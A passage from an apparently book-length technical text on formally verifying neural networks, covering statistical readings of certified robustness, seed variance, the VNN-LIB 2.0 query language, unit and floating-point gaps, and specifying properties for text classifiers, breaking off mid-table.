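The difficulty is finding C. Let h1 and h2 be the outputs of the two hidden neurons in the loan network, so that f = h1 + h2. The obvious contract, that h1 lies between 0 and 2 and h2 between 0 and 1, is true but too weak to prove f ≤ 2.5, because it allows h1 = 2 and h2 = 1 together, which no applicant produces. The proof works if we add the condition "h2 is at most 0.5 or h1 is at most 1.5". This condition holds because h2 can exceed 0.5 only if savings are below 0.5, and then h1 is below 1.5. In the second part of the proof, f is at most 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 in the first case and at most 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 in the second.

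In a large network, the values at a hidden layer have no obvious meaning, so people can't easily write such conditions by hand. Divya Gopinath and co-authors proposed in 2019 to infer them from patterns of neurons that are on or off. In the loan network, one such pattern is "the second hidden neuron is off", which implies that f equals x1 + x2 and so can't exceed 2. Each such implication still needs a proof, and it covers only the inputs that produce the pattern.

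### Can a network be divided into modules?

Engineers usually verify large programs module by module, but a trained network may not have parts with separate jobs. In *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) tested whether classifiers can be divided into modules, each a smaller network for one class. They left the original weights unchanged and trained a program to choose which neurons each module should keep. The combined classifier returns the class whose module gives the highest score.

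A division had to meet three conditions. Among the 20% of samples with the smallest margins, the combined classifier could disagree with the original on at most 10%. Any two modules could share at most half of all the neurons they used between them. Each module had to drop at least 30% of the original neurons.

A small version of the language model BERT met all three conditions on DBPedia-14, a dataset of texts in 14 categories. The combined classifier disagreed with the original on 5.2% of the low-margin samples. The same kind of model failed on AG News, a dataset of news articles on four topics, where the disagreement was 21.3%. On CIFAR-10, the combined versions of two image classifiers, ResNet-34 and DeiT-small, also disagreed too often with the originals.

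The condition on shared neurons proved important. On DBPedia-14, an existing method for removing weights kept disagreement below 1%, but its fourteen modules were almost identical, with 99.4% overlap.

Lee and colleagues conclude that language models, but not vision models, can be divided this way. The evidence for such a general difference is weak, because one of the two language tasks failed and all the image results come from one dataset.

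Even the successful division doesn't support a modular proof. Lee and colleagues measured how often the combined classifier agreed with the original on samples, and the two differed on about one in twenty samples near a decision boundary. A proof that the combined classifier is robust therefore doesn't guarantee that the original is. To transfer the proof, we would have to show that the two classifiers agree on every input that meets the precondition, which is itself a property of two runs.

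## What do checks around test inputs say about other inputs?

People often report a network's robustness by running a verifier on the epsilon-balls around some test images and counting the proofs. These balls leave out almost the whole domain, so treating each image as a case does not give a valid case split, which has to cover every input that meets the precondition. The proofs are a sample of the network's behaviour, so any conclusion about other inputs has to be statistical.

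### How little the balls cover

A grey-scale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a point in [0,1]^784. An L-infinity ball of radius 0.1 is a cube with sides of 0.2, so it takes five to span each axis. Covering the domain takes

5^784 ≈ 10^548

balls. No cleverer arrangement needs fewer, because each ball fills at most 0.2^784 of the volume. The balls around the 10,000 MNIST test images cover at most one part in 10^544.

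Most of that volume is noise, so a fairer test is whether the balls contain other realistic digits. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) measured the distance from each MNIST test image to the nearest other one in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*. The smallest distance was 0.33, so balls of radius 0.1 around the test images don't touch. Proofs for the balls around 9,999 of the 10,000 images would not cover the last one, and they probably wouldn't cover a newly written digit either.

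In *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) trained a single-feature classifier on five numbers, with 0, 0.3 and 0.4 in one class and 0.7 and 1 in the other. Its prediction changes at about 0.6946. The nearest training point is 0.7, so the classifier is robust around all five points for any radius below 0.0054. It isn't robust at 0.6946 for any radius.

They conclude that certification is futile and that results showing that networks are robust are "necessarily incorrect". This goes too far, because a proof about the ball around 0.7 is correct for that ball. With a radius of 0.005, only inputs between about 0.69 and 0.70 are fragile, which is 1% of the numbers from 0 to 1. The practical question is how often fragile inputs occur, since every useful classifier has some.

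### Certified accuracy as an estimate

Suppose we draw 1,000 inputs at random, and 900 of them pass (right class and proved robust). The usual 95% interval for the certified accuracy is

0.9 ± 1.96 · √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1000) = 0.9 ± 0.019,

or about 88.1% to 91.9%. This applies to new inputs from the same distribution, with the same network, radius, verifier and time limit. The number of pixels doesn't appear in the formula, so 1,000 checks are as informative about images as about loan applicants with two features.

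We can't tell from the interval which new inputs would pass. We can run the verifier on a particular new image, but without a label we learn only whether the network's prediction is stable, not whether it is correct.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues point out in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) that ordinary test accuracy is also a statistical estimate, and that claims of high reliability require large samples. If all 1,000 inputs pass, we can be 95% confident that the true pass rate is above 99.7%. To claim 99.99% with the same confidence, we would need about 30,000 inputs without a failure.

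### One sample for many radii

Certified accuracy uses a single radius, but users may want to know how robustness depends on the radius and the network's confidence. In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) determine this relationship from one random sample. For each input, they record the network's confidence and the distance to the nearest input with a different class.

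If no sampled input with a confidence of at least κ has a counterexample closer than ρ, their theorem limits how often inputs with such counterexamples occur among all inputs with at least that confidence. The theorem holds for all permitted pairs of κ and ρ at once, so a user can choose the pair after seeing the results. To prevent vacuous guarantees, κ must be low enough for the sample to show that a minimum share of inputs reaches it.

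For a minimum share of 10% and 95% confidence, the formula requires about 6,500 local checks to show that fewer than 10% of the confident inputs are fragile, and about 80,000 to show that fewer than 1% are. If we fixed κ and ρ beforehand and already knew that 10% of inputs reach κ, about 300 checks would be enough for the 10% limit. None of these numbers depends on the number of pixels or classes.

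Blohm and colleagues also allow attacks in place of verifiers, which makes the method practical for large networks, but the guarantee then concerns only counterexamples the attack can find.

### When the estimate no longer applies

The share of inputs for which a network is robust can change when the input distribution changes. Among loan applicants with no savings, the small network accepts those with incomes above 0.5, so its answer is robust at radius 0.1 for incomes up to 0.4 and above 0.6. If incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the network is robust for 80% of these applicants. If the next year's incomes are spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7, it is robust for only 50%, although every earlier proof is still correct. Testing more of the first year's applicants would only have narrowed the interval around 80%.

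The same limit applies to artificial inputs. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) samples its inputs from a generator program. The generator can produce any number of them, but the result applies to the generator's distribution, which may differ from the distribution of inputs the classifier receives in use.

Reusing a test set to choose among networks can also overstate the chosen network's certified accuracy. Suppose a team verifies 20 networks on the same 1,000 inputs and reports the best result. If each has a true certified accuracy of 90% and their results vary independently, the best will score about 91.8%. The interval around this figure, roughly 90.1% to 93.5%, excludes the true value. The effect is smaller when networks are trained on the same data, because they tend to fail on the same inputs. Testing the chosen network again on fresh inputs corrects the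 problem.

### Ten networks with different random seeds

A random seed is a number that determines the random choices made in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) tested how much certification depends on the seed. They trained ten small image networks on MNIST and ten to recognise frost in pictures of the surface of Mars, varying only the seed within each group. They used ordinary training, with no extra term for robustness, and stopped at a test accuracy of 99.4% for MNIST and 84% for Mars.

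The verifier α,β-CROWN then had five minutes for each of the first 100 test images. The table shows some of the results.

| Dataset | L-infinity radius | Average share of images proved robust | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
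| Mars | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 points |
| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The accuracy of the MNIST networks had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points, so these differences weren't visible in accuracy. They are so large partly because the average falls steeply at these radii, so a slightly more robust network can have many more proofs. Some of the variation may also come from how easy each network is to verify, since a proof that takes more than five minutes doesn't count.

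Le and Cao also split the 100 images into two halves to see whether the best seeds on one half were best on the other. On MNIST, the correlation between the halves was at least 0.966. On Mars, it was as low as 0.311, and they warn that a "lucky" seed may not stay ahead on new data. But with 100 images, chance alone could give equally robust networks scores with a standard deviation of up to about 5 points. At most radii, the Mars networks varied only a little more than this, so there was little real difference between them that could show up in both halves.

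A single reported figure can therefore be accurate for one network but a poor estimate of its training method's average. The interval of ±1.9 points in the earlier example is valid for the tested network, whatever its seed. Supporting a claim about the method requires testing several networks trained with different seeds, and even ten may not be enough. For MNIST at radius 0.007, ten seeds give a 95% interval of roughly ±21 points for the method's average.

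Le and Cao list eleven papers that report improvements of 2 to 10 points in certified robustness without confidence intervals, including LipNeXt, which reports 8%. They call such results unconvincing. However, these papers mostly use training methods or architectures designed for certification, and Le and Cao did not measure how much results from those vary between seeds. Their experiment is a good reason to report several seeds, but it doesn't show that the published improvements are due to chance.

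They also object to choosing the best seed after verification, because this reuses the test set. Someone who needs one good network can still compare seeds on one set of inputs if they report the figure from another set.

### Verifying balls in groups

Larger samples give narrower intervals but take longer to verify. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen reduce the time by proving several balls robust together. Their program, BaVerLy, works as follows:

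1. It forms a small group, or mini-batch, of inputs that have the same predicted class and activate similar neurons.
2. It analyses each ball separately up to a chosen hidden layer.
3. It merges the resulting sets of values and tries to prove the rest of the network's behaviour for all of them at once.
4. If this fails, it picks out a ball that may not be robust, checks that one separately and continues with the others.

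We can do this by hand for the balls of radius 0.1 around the loan applicants at (0.8, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.1). The hidden neurons' outputs are at least 0.8 and 0.4 in the first ball, and at least 0.8 and 0.6 in the second. In the merged set, they are still at least 0.8 and 0.4, so f is at least 1.2 and the network accepts every applicant in either ball.

BaVerLy was on average 2.3 times as fast as checking the balls one by one, and 4.1 times as fast in the best case, where the total time fell from 24 hours to 6. It is sound and complete, so it gives the same answer for each ball as checking that ball separately. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen state that there is no guarantee for balls outside the given set.

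A merged proof can sometimes help with a new input, though. The ball of radius 0.1 around (0.85, 0.15) contains applicants who are in neither of the first two balls, such as (0.95, 0.25). But the new ball's hidden values lie within the merged set, so the second half of the proof applies to it too. Methods from earlier work on "shared certificates" store proofs of this kind and reuse them for new inputs. Each new ball still needs a check that its hidden values fall inside a stored set.

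### Resilience

*Beyond Robustness* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2021) addresses a different weakness of test sets. It describes a classifier that is robust on 70% of one test set but only 40% of another with nearly the same inputs. The paper's stricter property, resilience, also covers the inputs that could have appeared in place of each test input.

Let N(x) be the neighbourhood of possible replacements for x, and A(z) the changes that an attacker could make to z. A classifier is resilient at x if it classifies x correctly, withstands every attack on x, and satisfies

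for all z in N(x) and all z' in A(z): class(z') = class(z).

If N and A are L-infinity balls with radii r and ε, this is equivalent to local robustness with the true label and radius r + ε. The input z must have the same class as x, although the formula doesn't directly require this, because a series of small steps connects them and no step can change the class. In the loan network, the applicant at (0.8, 0.2) is robust for radii below 0.3, so with an attack radius of 0.1, resilience holds for neighbourhoods with a radius below 0.2.

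Calzavara and colleagues tested decision trees and small groups of trees on three medical and biological datasets, with an attacker who could change one feature. They made 100 variants of each test set by replacing every record with a random neighbour. With the largest neighbourhoods, robustness typically differed by 4 to 7 points between the best and worst variants, while accuracy varied by about 1 to 4 points.

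Ranking classifiers by resilience instead of robustness can also reverse their order. On breast-cancer data, a tree trained against attacks was robust on 94.1% of test records, compared with 91.1% for an ordinary tree. But it was resilient on 79.3%, compared with 87.4% for the ordinary tree. The training may have prepared the first tree for attacks of one size and left it vulnerable to slightly larger changes.

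Resilience does not replace the statistical interval, because the replacement records are slightly altered copies of the originals, whereas a new random sample would contain different patients.

### Weighting cells by how often they occur

Zhao and colleagues estimate the probability that a classifier gets its next input wrong. They divide the input space into m cells, which together cover it as a case split would. For each cell, they estimate a weight w, the probability that an input in actual use falls there, and an error rate e, the share of inputs in the cell that the network misclassifies. The overall probability of an error is

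w_1·e_1 + w_2·e_2 + ... + w_m·e_m.

Engineers can compare the result with a safety target. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) derives such targets from fault trees, diagrams of how component failures combine to cause an accident.

For example, suppose every loan applicant has savings of 0.55. The network then accepts those with incomes above 0.45, but suppose it should accept only those with incomes above 0.6. If we divide incomes into five cells of width 0.2, all the errors are in the third cell, from 0.4 to 0.6, where the network wrongly accepts three quarters of the range. If each cell has a weight of 20%, the probability of an error is 0.2 × 0.75 = 15%.

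This calculation depends on several assumptions:

- **The weights match future use.** If 60% of later applicants fall in the third cell, the true probability of an error is 45%.
- **Inputs are spread evenly within each cell.** If everyone in the third cell has an income of at most 0.45, the network makes no errors. If everyone there has an income above 0.45, it is wrong about all of them, and the total is 20%. A proof that the network is right throughout a cell makes this assumption unnecessary for that cell.
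- **Each cell has one correct answer.** Zhao and colleagues make the cells smaller than the shortest distance between examples with different labels. In lending, two people with the same finances can have different outcomes, so no cell is small enough. If a cell contains examples with different labels, they set its error rate to 1 to be cautious.
- **In cells without labelled examples, the network does better than random guessing.** The method takes the network's most common answer in such a cell as correct. In the third cell that answer is "accept", so the method would record an error rate of 25% instead of 75%, and a total of 5% instead of 15%.
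- **The estimates for different cells are independent.** If one mistake affects many cells, the errors don't average out and the confidence interval is too narrow.

Zhao and colleagues tried the method on points in a unit square, which they divided into 250 × 250 cells. They estimated an error probability of 0.49%, although the network's ordinary test error was 1.8%. If the test points come from the same distribution as the inputs in use, both figures estimate the same probability. One possible reason for the gap is that the rule for cells without labels misses errors.

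The paper's upper confidence limit of 0.4899% is also doubtful. It matches the paper's formula only if the number listed as the variance is the standard deviation. If that number is the variance, the limit should be about 0.88%.

For images, there are again far too many cells to check, so Zhao and colleagues used a generative model to compress each image to 8 numbers for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, and divided this smaller space into cells. They checked only the cells with the highest weights, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10, which takes about 20 and 43 hours at the reported speeds. They estimated error probabilities of 3.7% and 23.4%, without confidence limits. For the remaining cells, they suggest the cautious assumption that the network is always wrong. If those cells account for 1% of use, this adds one percentage point to the estimate, which is too much for anyone who needs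 to show an error rate below 1%.

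## How is a property written for a tool, and what can change on the way?

A verifier checks the query in its input file, and this query may differ from the property its author intended. The author has to turn an English sentence into a formula, convert real-world quantities into the network's inputs, and choose which kind of arithmetic the proof covers. A mistake in any of these steps can lead to a valid proof of the wrong property.

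### From a sentence to a query

Take the bank's rule that nobody without an income gets a loan. For the small network, the formula is

for all x1, x2: if x1 = 0 and 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1, then f(x1, x2) ≤ 1.

VNN-LIB is the standard query language of the annual verification competition. The query doesn't contain the network, which comes in a separate file in a format called ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange). In VNN-LIB 2.0, the current version, the query for this rule starts with a line giving the version number and continues:

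```
(declare-network loan
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (== X[0] 0.0))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 1.0))
```

The network has two inputs and one output. VNN-LIB indices start at 0, so X[0] is the income x1 and X[1] is the savings x2. Operators come before their arguments, so the last line means "the output is above 1".

This last line is the opposite of what the bank wants. VNN-LIB has no way to write "for all". A verifier only checks whether some input makes all the assertions in a query true at once, so the user has to describe a counterexample, here an applicant with no income whom the network accepts. If the result is UNSAT, no such applicant exists and the rule is proved. Cordeiro and colleagues criticise VNN-LIB for making people negate the property by hand.

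The negation is easy to get wrong. If the author forgets it and writes `(<= Y[0] 1.0)`, the verifier returns SAT and may present the applicant at (0, 0), whom the network correctly rejects, as a counterexample. Writing `>=` instead of `>` also makes the true rule look false. The verifier returns SAT because f is exactly 1 at (0, 1), but the network rejects that applicant too, since ties go to "reject".

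### What version 1.0 left undefined

In May 2026, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, listed four weaknesses of the previous version:

- It had no formal syntax, meaning exact rules for what counts as a valid query, so different solvers accepted incompatible variants.
- It could express only properties of a single network with one input and one output, each of which could be a whole list of numbers.
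- It had no type system, so authors couldn't say whether a proof should treat numbers as exact or as rounded by a computer.
- It had no semantics, meaning a definition of the mathematical problem that each query stands for. Without one, nobody can prove that a solver, or a program that generates queries, is correct.

Because the query language could not express some properties, people built parts of them into the network. Ladner and colleagues describe two such benchmarks from the competition. In one, the condition on the outputs depends on the inputs, so the designers added a connection that copies the inputs to the output layer. In the other, which concerns power grids, the designers added sines and cosines to the network, which the query language lacked. Roy and colleagues object to merging networks for this purpose because people then verify a different file from the one they deploy.

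The missing semantics was harder to fix, because a query's meaning depends on that of the ONNX file, and ONNX has no formal semantics either. Cordeiro and colleagues found that its documentation explained convolution, a basic operation in image networks, in one sentence: it "consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output".

Roy and colleagues therefore defined VNN-LIB 2.0 without reference to any particular version of ONNX. They list what a model format must supply, such as its number types and the function each model computes, and define what queries mean in terms of that list. They also wrote the whole standard in Agda, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to make sure the standard's parts are consistent. This makes the query language precise, but the meaning of a query is still only as clear as the meaning of the network file. A working group began defining a subset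 of ONNX for safety-related uses in 2024 and had announced no release date by 2026.

### Several networks in one query

The bank's other rule, that a rejected applicant must still be rejected if their income falls, needs a query with two runs of the network:

```
(declare-network before
  (declare-input A real [2])
  (declare-output FA real [1]))
(declare-network after
  (equal-to before)
  (declare-input B real [2])
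  (declare-output FB real [1]))
(assert (<= B[0] A[0]))
(assert (== B[1] A[1]))
(assert (<= FA[0] 1.0))
(assert (> FB[0] 1.0))
```

The full query also limits each input to the range from 0 to 1. The `equal-to` line makes both declarations refer to the same ONNX file. In version 1.0, the query's author had to create a new file containing two copies of the network, a construction called self-composition. According to Roy and colleagues, solvers then can't share bounds between the copies. The new declaration marks the copies as identical, so the solver can reuse its results.

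A similar line, `isomorphic-to`, declares two networks with the same structure but different weights. A bank could use it to check that retraining never changes anyone's score by more than 0.1. Version 2.0 also lets a query refer to the values at a hidden layer. Proofs that split a network between two layers need this feature.

The 2026 competition was the first to use version 2.0. All 24 benchmarks in its regular track came in both version 1.0 and version 2.0, and four of the six in its extended track came only in version 2.0. Two of these four use the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, one to check monotonicity and the other to compare networks with the same structure. The verifiers PyRAT and CORA were among the tools that attempted both. Ladner and colleagues report that tools could read most of the version 2.0 queries and used version 1.0 when a query contained something they didn't support.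 SobolBox, a tool that searches for counterexamples, accepted only version 1.0, and Agate couldn't yet read strict inequalities such as the last line of each query above. The organisers want to drop version 1.0 next year.

### Units and the embedding gap

Suppose the bank divides income and savings in dollars by 100,000 to get x1 and x2. The rule "reject anyone with an income of up to $20,000 and savings of up to $50,000" then becomes x1 ≤ 0.2 and x2 ≤ 0.5. The highest value of f in this region is 0.7, so the rule holds.

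Later, a programmer changes the divisor to 50,000 but doesn't change the network or the query. The verifier still returns UNSAT, but the query now covers only incomes up to $10,000 and savings up to $25,000. An applicant with an income of $20,000 and savings of $50,000 is encoded as (0.4, 1), has f = 1.4 and gets the loan. This breaks the rule in dollars, although the proof is still correct for the numbers in the query.

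The embedding gap is this difference between a property of real objects and a property of the vectors that represent them. Units are one source of it, and Cordeiro and colleagues describe another, a yes-or-no answer stored as 1 or 0. Restricting a verifier to these two values makes verification much harder, so people usually allow any value from 0 to 1. A proof for the whole range also covers the two real answers, but a counterexample at 0.97 is meaningless because it matches neither of them.

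Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, present a language for closing the gap. The user writes the property in the units of the problem, along with the function that converts these units into network inputs. Their example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide, with a changing crosswind. A network receives the current and previous readings of the car's distance from the centre line and returns a change in sideways velocity. The car is at most 3 metres from the centre while it stays on the road, and the sensor can be off by 0.25 metres, so the property covers readings of up to 3.25 metres either way. For these readings, it requires that

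−1.25 < velocity change + 2 · current reading − previous reading < 1.25.

The network's inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the conversion adds 4 to each reading and divides by 8. A reading of 3.25 metres therefore becomes 7.25 / 8 = 0.90625, and −3.25 metres becomes 0.09375. If we write p and q for the converted current and previous readings, the condition turns into

2.75 < velocity change + 16p − 8q < 5.25.

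An engineer who knows about cars could check the first version but would have trouble with the second. Vehicle converts the property automatically and produces two queries for the verifier Marabou, one for outputs that are too high and one for outputs that are too low. If Marabou finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it back into metres.

Vehicle also compiles the same text into a loss function for training and into Agda code. Daggitt and colleagues used Agda to prove that the car never leaves the road, provided that the wind shifts by at most 1 per time step and the network satisfies the property. Agda can't handle large networks, so the code refers to Marabou's stored result and a fingerprint of the network file. If someone retrains the network, the fingerprint no longer matches and the Agda proof fails. A similar check would have caught a retrained loan network, but it would have caught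 the new divisor only if the bank's software took its conversion from the same specification.

Vehicle can't verify more than Marabou can. It returns an error for non-linear conditions and for properties that mix "for all" with "there exists". Proofs in Agda also depend on Vehicle correctly reporting that the network passed.

### A gliding drone

Kessler and colleagues tried Vehicle on a less tidy problem, a controller they designed for a tiny drone modelled on the winged seed of the Javan cucumber. The drone steers by shifting its centre of mass and should glide down along a straight line. Ideally, they wanted to prove that, however it starts, the drone eventually stays within a fixed distance of the line.

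They couldn't write this property for either of their tools. Marabou doesn't handle the differential equations that describe the flight, and CORA, which does, can follow the drone only for a limited time. So they replaced the property with two kinds of simpler ones, neither of which implies the original. In Vehicle, they described single decisions, such as "if the drone is at least a distance d above the line, the network makes it pitch down". In CORA, they checked whether the drone was within 2 units of the line after 20 seconds.

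The Vehicle proofs succeeded only for large distances. With ordinary training, the pitch-down rule held from d = 46, and adversarial training reduced this to d = 30. The matching rule for a drone below the line held only from d = 42, whatever the training method. Kessler and colleagues say the resulting region is so wide "as to be useless in real applications".

The figure of 46 may mean even less than that. The horizontal positions in the study go up to 41.7, and the starting heights in the CORA experiment go up to 4.29. If the heights in the training data don't exceed 4.29 either, the drone can never be more than 45.99 above the line, and the rule is vacuously true.

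In CORA, the network with adversarial training reached the goal and the ordinary one did not. But only the drone's starting height varied, between 1.43 and 4.29, and the other five numbers describing its state were fixed.

The tools also affected how the team wrote the properties. To write a property that compares two runs, they had to duplicate the network in its ONNX file. They wrote this property in converted units to avoid scaling problems, which meant losing the main advantage of Vehicle. CORA didn't support unit conversion, so they added the conversion to the network as extra layers.

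### When the loss doesn't match the property

A formula has to be translated into a loss before it can guide training, and methods called differentiable logics do this. A simple translation of "f ≤ 1" is max(0, f − 1), which is 0 when the condition holds and grows with the size of the violation.

Translating a property into a training loss discards information in two ways. First, "f < 1" and "f ≤ 1" get the same loss, although the loan network satisfies only "f ≤ 1" for applicants without an income. Second, the property covers all inputs, but training can calculate the loss only at particular ones. For example, the network violates the rule that nobody with an income of at most 0.01 gets a loan, but the average loss over random applicants in this range is only about 0.00002, so the network appears to satisfy the rule.

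The difference was large for the drone networks. Kessler and colleagues trained some of them with differentiable logics, using the two pitch rules with d = 2, a distance at which the training data contained no counterexamples. After training, the best proof for the pitch-down rule started at d = 27, and the best proof for the rule about a drone below the line still started at d = 42.

People can also train for one property and verify another. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that this has happened even with robustness, which has several definitions. The drone team knowingly trained for Lipschitz robustness and verified a weaker property. Vehicle prevents accidental mismatches by generating the loss and the queries from the same specification, and Daggitt and colleagues have proved in Agda that the two are equivalent in a general sense. They add that training with the loss still doesn't guarantee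 the property, and that nobody yet knows how to provide such a guarantee in general.

### Proofs about numbers that computers don't use

Most verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, but the deployed network usually uses 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have gaps between them. Just above 1, the gap is about 0.00000012.

This can make a verifier report a counterexample that doesn't exist in practice. For the applicant at (0.00000001, 1), the exact value of f is 1.00000001, so the network should accept, but in 32-bit arithmetic the sum rounds to 1, so the network rejects.

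The opposite error is worse, because a proved property can fail. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* gives an example with SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of ReLU:

SoftSign(x) = x / (|x| + 1).

Over the real numbers, SoftSign(x) = x/(1 + |x|) always increases with x. In 32-bit arithmetic, SoftSign(15) is 15/16 = 0.9375, but SoftSign(15.00000286) is 0.93749994, which is lower. Adding 1 to the second input should give 16.00000286, but this lies halfway between two 32-bit numbers and the computer rounds it up to 16.00000381. The larger denominator makes the result too small. A proof over the real numbers that a higher income never lowers the result would be correct, but the program would violate the property.

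Such errors can also affect whole networks. Cordeiro and colleagues describe an algorithm by Jia and Rinard that searches for floating-point counterexamples to properties proved over the real numbers. Rounding also depends on the order in which a computer adds numbers. An ONNX file doesn't specify this order, so the same file can behave slightly differently on two machines.

Until 2026, the verification competition dealt with rounding by accepting counterexamples that violated the query's conditions within a small tolerance. For the rule about applicants without an income, a tolerance of 0.0001 would allow the applicant at (0.00005, 1), where f = 1.00005, as a counterexample. One tool could then prove the rule and another refute it, and both would count as correct.

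The 2026 rules require the input to satisfy the query exactly. The organisers then run the network on it in a fixed software environment. If the output misses the condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the result no longer counts against a tool that returned UNSAT, so a near miss can't discredit a valid proof. However, a tool that submitted the applicant at (0, 1), where f is exactly 1, would still get full points for refuting a true rule. Ladner and colleagues call the new rule a compromise.

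VNN-LIB 2.0 makes the choice of arithmetic explicit. The two loan queries use `real`, which means the solver is allowed to ignore rounding and the author accepts that the result may be unsound. Using `float32` instead would make the queries about 32-bit arithmetic. Few verifiers can answer such queries, though PyRAT's developers say that its analysis is sound for floating-point numbers when it runs on an ordinary processor.

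Another approach is to verify the program code that runs the network, using tools for ordinary software. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tested eight such tools on 912 pieces of neural-network code with known answers. On average, they gave a correct answer for 11%, a wrong one for 3%, and no verdict for the rest, so roughly one in five of their verdicts was wrong. The largest networks in the test had 170,000 parameters, which is small by current standards.

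Networks that use whole numbers avoid some of the rounding problems, but they need different verification methods. For proofs over the real numbers, Marabou can produce a certificate that a separate program checks. Marabou's own checker uses floating-point arithmetic, so it can make rounding errors too. Another checker, written in Imandra, a language for verified programs, calculates exactly but takes longer. Even an exact checker confirms only the proof about real numbers, which doesn't cover rounding in the deployed network.

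## How are properties specified for text classifiers?

A text classifier assigns a piece of text to a class, such as "medical question" or "harmful request". Neural networks compute with numbers, so an encoder network first turns the text into a vector called an embedding. A second, smaller network then computes class scores from the embedding. Training places the embeddings of sentences with similar meanings near each other, though only approximately.

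Proofs usually cover only the second network because the encoder is too large to verify. Even the basic version of the encoder BERT has about 110 million parameters, while the best verifier at the time of *ANTONIO* (Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues, 2023) could handle a few hundred thousand neurons.

### Why an epsilon-ball says little about text

Sentences don't vary continuously as images do. Every point in a small ball around an image is another image with slightly different brightness values, but no sentence lies one hundredth of the way from "Are you a robot?" to "Are you a doctor?". Most points in an epsilon-ball around a sentence's embedding are not the embedding of any sentence, which is an instance of the embedding gap. We also can't tell from the radius which sentences the ball contains, because there is no way to turn an arbitrary vector back into text.

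A proof over a small ball may cover no sentence except the original, making it no more informative than running the network once on that sentence, while a large ball may contain sentences with other meanings. *ANTONIO* calls the usual approach "mathematically sound but pragmatically useless" for text.

### Finite sets of edits

One alternative is to list the permitted edits. For a sentence with words w_1 to w_n, let S(w_i) be the set of words allowed in position i, including w_i itself. The property is

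for all u_1 in S(w_1), ..., u_n in S(w_n): class(u_1 ... u_n) = class(w_1 ... w_n).

This perturbation set is finite, and every counterexample is a text that people can read. But the set grows quickly. If each of ten words has four synonyms, there are 5^10 versions of the sentence, or about 9.8 million.

In 2019, Robin Jia and co-authors found a way to verify all the versions at once. Their networks embed each word separately. For each position, the method encloses the embeddings of the permitted words in a box, then propagates the boxes through the network using interval bounds. The boxes also contain points that match no word, so the proof can fail even when the property is true.

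The survey *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) lists networks of around 100,000 parameters for this approach. For models a thousand times larger, researchers have used randomised smoothing, which runs the classifier on many randomly altered copies of the input and returns the most common answer. The guarantee holds only with high probability, and it applies to the majority vote rather than to the original classifier.

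The list of edits can also be wrong. Replacing "good" with "best" can change whether one sentence follows from another. Adding a negation turns "pain when straightening knee" into "no pain when straightening knee", so Casadio and colleagues don't use negation on medical questions, but they use it on questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, because "Can u tell me if you are not a chatbot?" means the same with or without "not".

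Some rules about edits constrain the model's confidence instead of the class it predicts. Johannes Welbl and co-authors proposed in 2020 that a model should not become more confident when words are deleted from its input. A model that ignores most of a sentence can violate this rule, but so can a model that works well. For example, if "slow but" is deleted from "a slow but wonderful film", it is reasonable for the model to become more confident that the review is positive.

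### Boxes around embedded paraphrases

The *ANTONIO* tool uses edits to build a region in the embedding space:

1. It edits a sentence in several ways, for example by adding typing errors, deleting words or asking a language model to rephrase it.
2. It embeds the original and all the edited versions.
3. It records the lowest and highest value of each coordinate, which define a box.
4. It asks a verifier whether the second network gives the correct class throughout the box.

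The boxes can have corners that are far from any of the sentences. For example, let the two inputs of the loan network be the coordinates of an embedding, and let "accept" mean "this question asks whether the user is talking to a robot". Suppose two versions of a question are at (0.3, 0.9) and (0.7, 0.3), and the network accepts both, with f = 1.2 and f = 1.4. Their box also has a corner at (0.3, 0.3), where f is only 0.6, so the proof fails.

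*ANTONIO* reduces this problem by rotating the axes to match the directions in which the embeddings vary most. With only two points, the rotated box shrinks to the line between them, where f never falls below 1.08, so the proof succeeds. The tool can also shrink a box to exclude known sentences of another class, or divide the sentences into clusters and give each cluster its own box.

Casadio and colleagues tested such regions on two datasets. The first, R-U-A-Robot, contains variations on "Are you a robot?", which a chatbot may have a legal duty to answer truthfully. The second contains medical questions, which a chatbot may need to recognise to avoid giving harmful advice. The researchers reduced each embedding to 30 numbers and trained networks with 128 hidden neurons, which were about 94% accurate.

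They measured how many regions a verifier could prove and how many newly generated sentence variants fell inside the regions. The table gives the percentages for R-U-A-Robot first and medical questions second. The third row uses word edits for R-U-A-Robot and rephrased sentences for medical questions.

| Region | Proved by ERAN (incomplete) | Proved by Marabou (complete) | New variants inside |
|---|---|---|---|
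| L-infinity balls of radius 0.005 | 88.7 / 97.9 | not given | 1.95 / 0.09 |
| L-infinity balls of radius 0.05 | 0.0 / 5.0 | 1.8 / 38.0 | 38.5 / 28.5 |
| Boxes around edited sentences | 1.8 / 50.1 | 11.7 / 61.6 | 47.7 / 28.7 |
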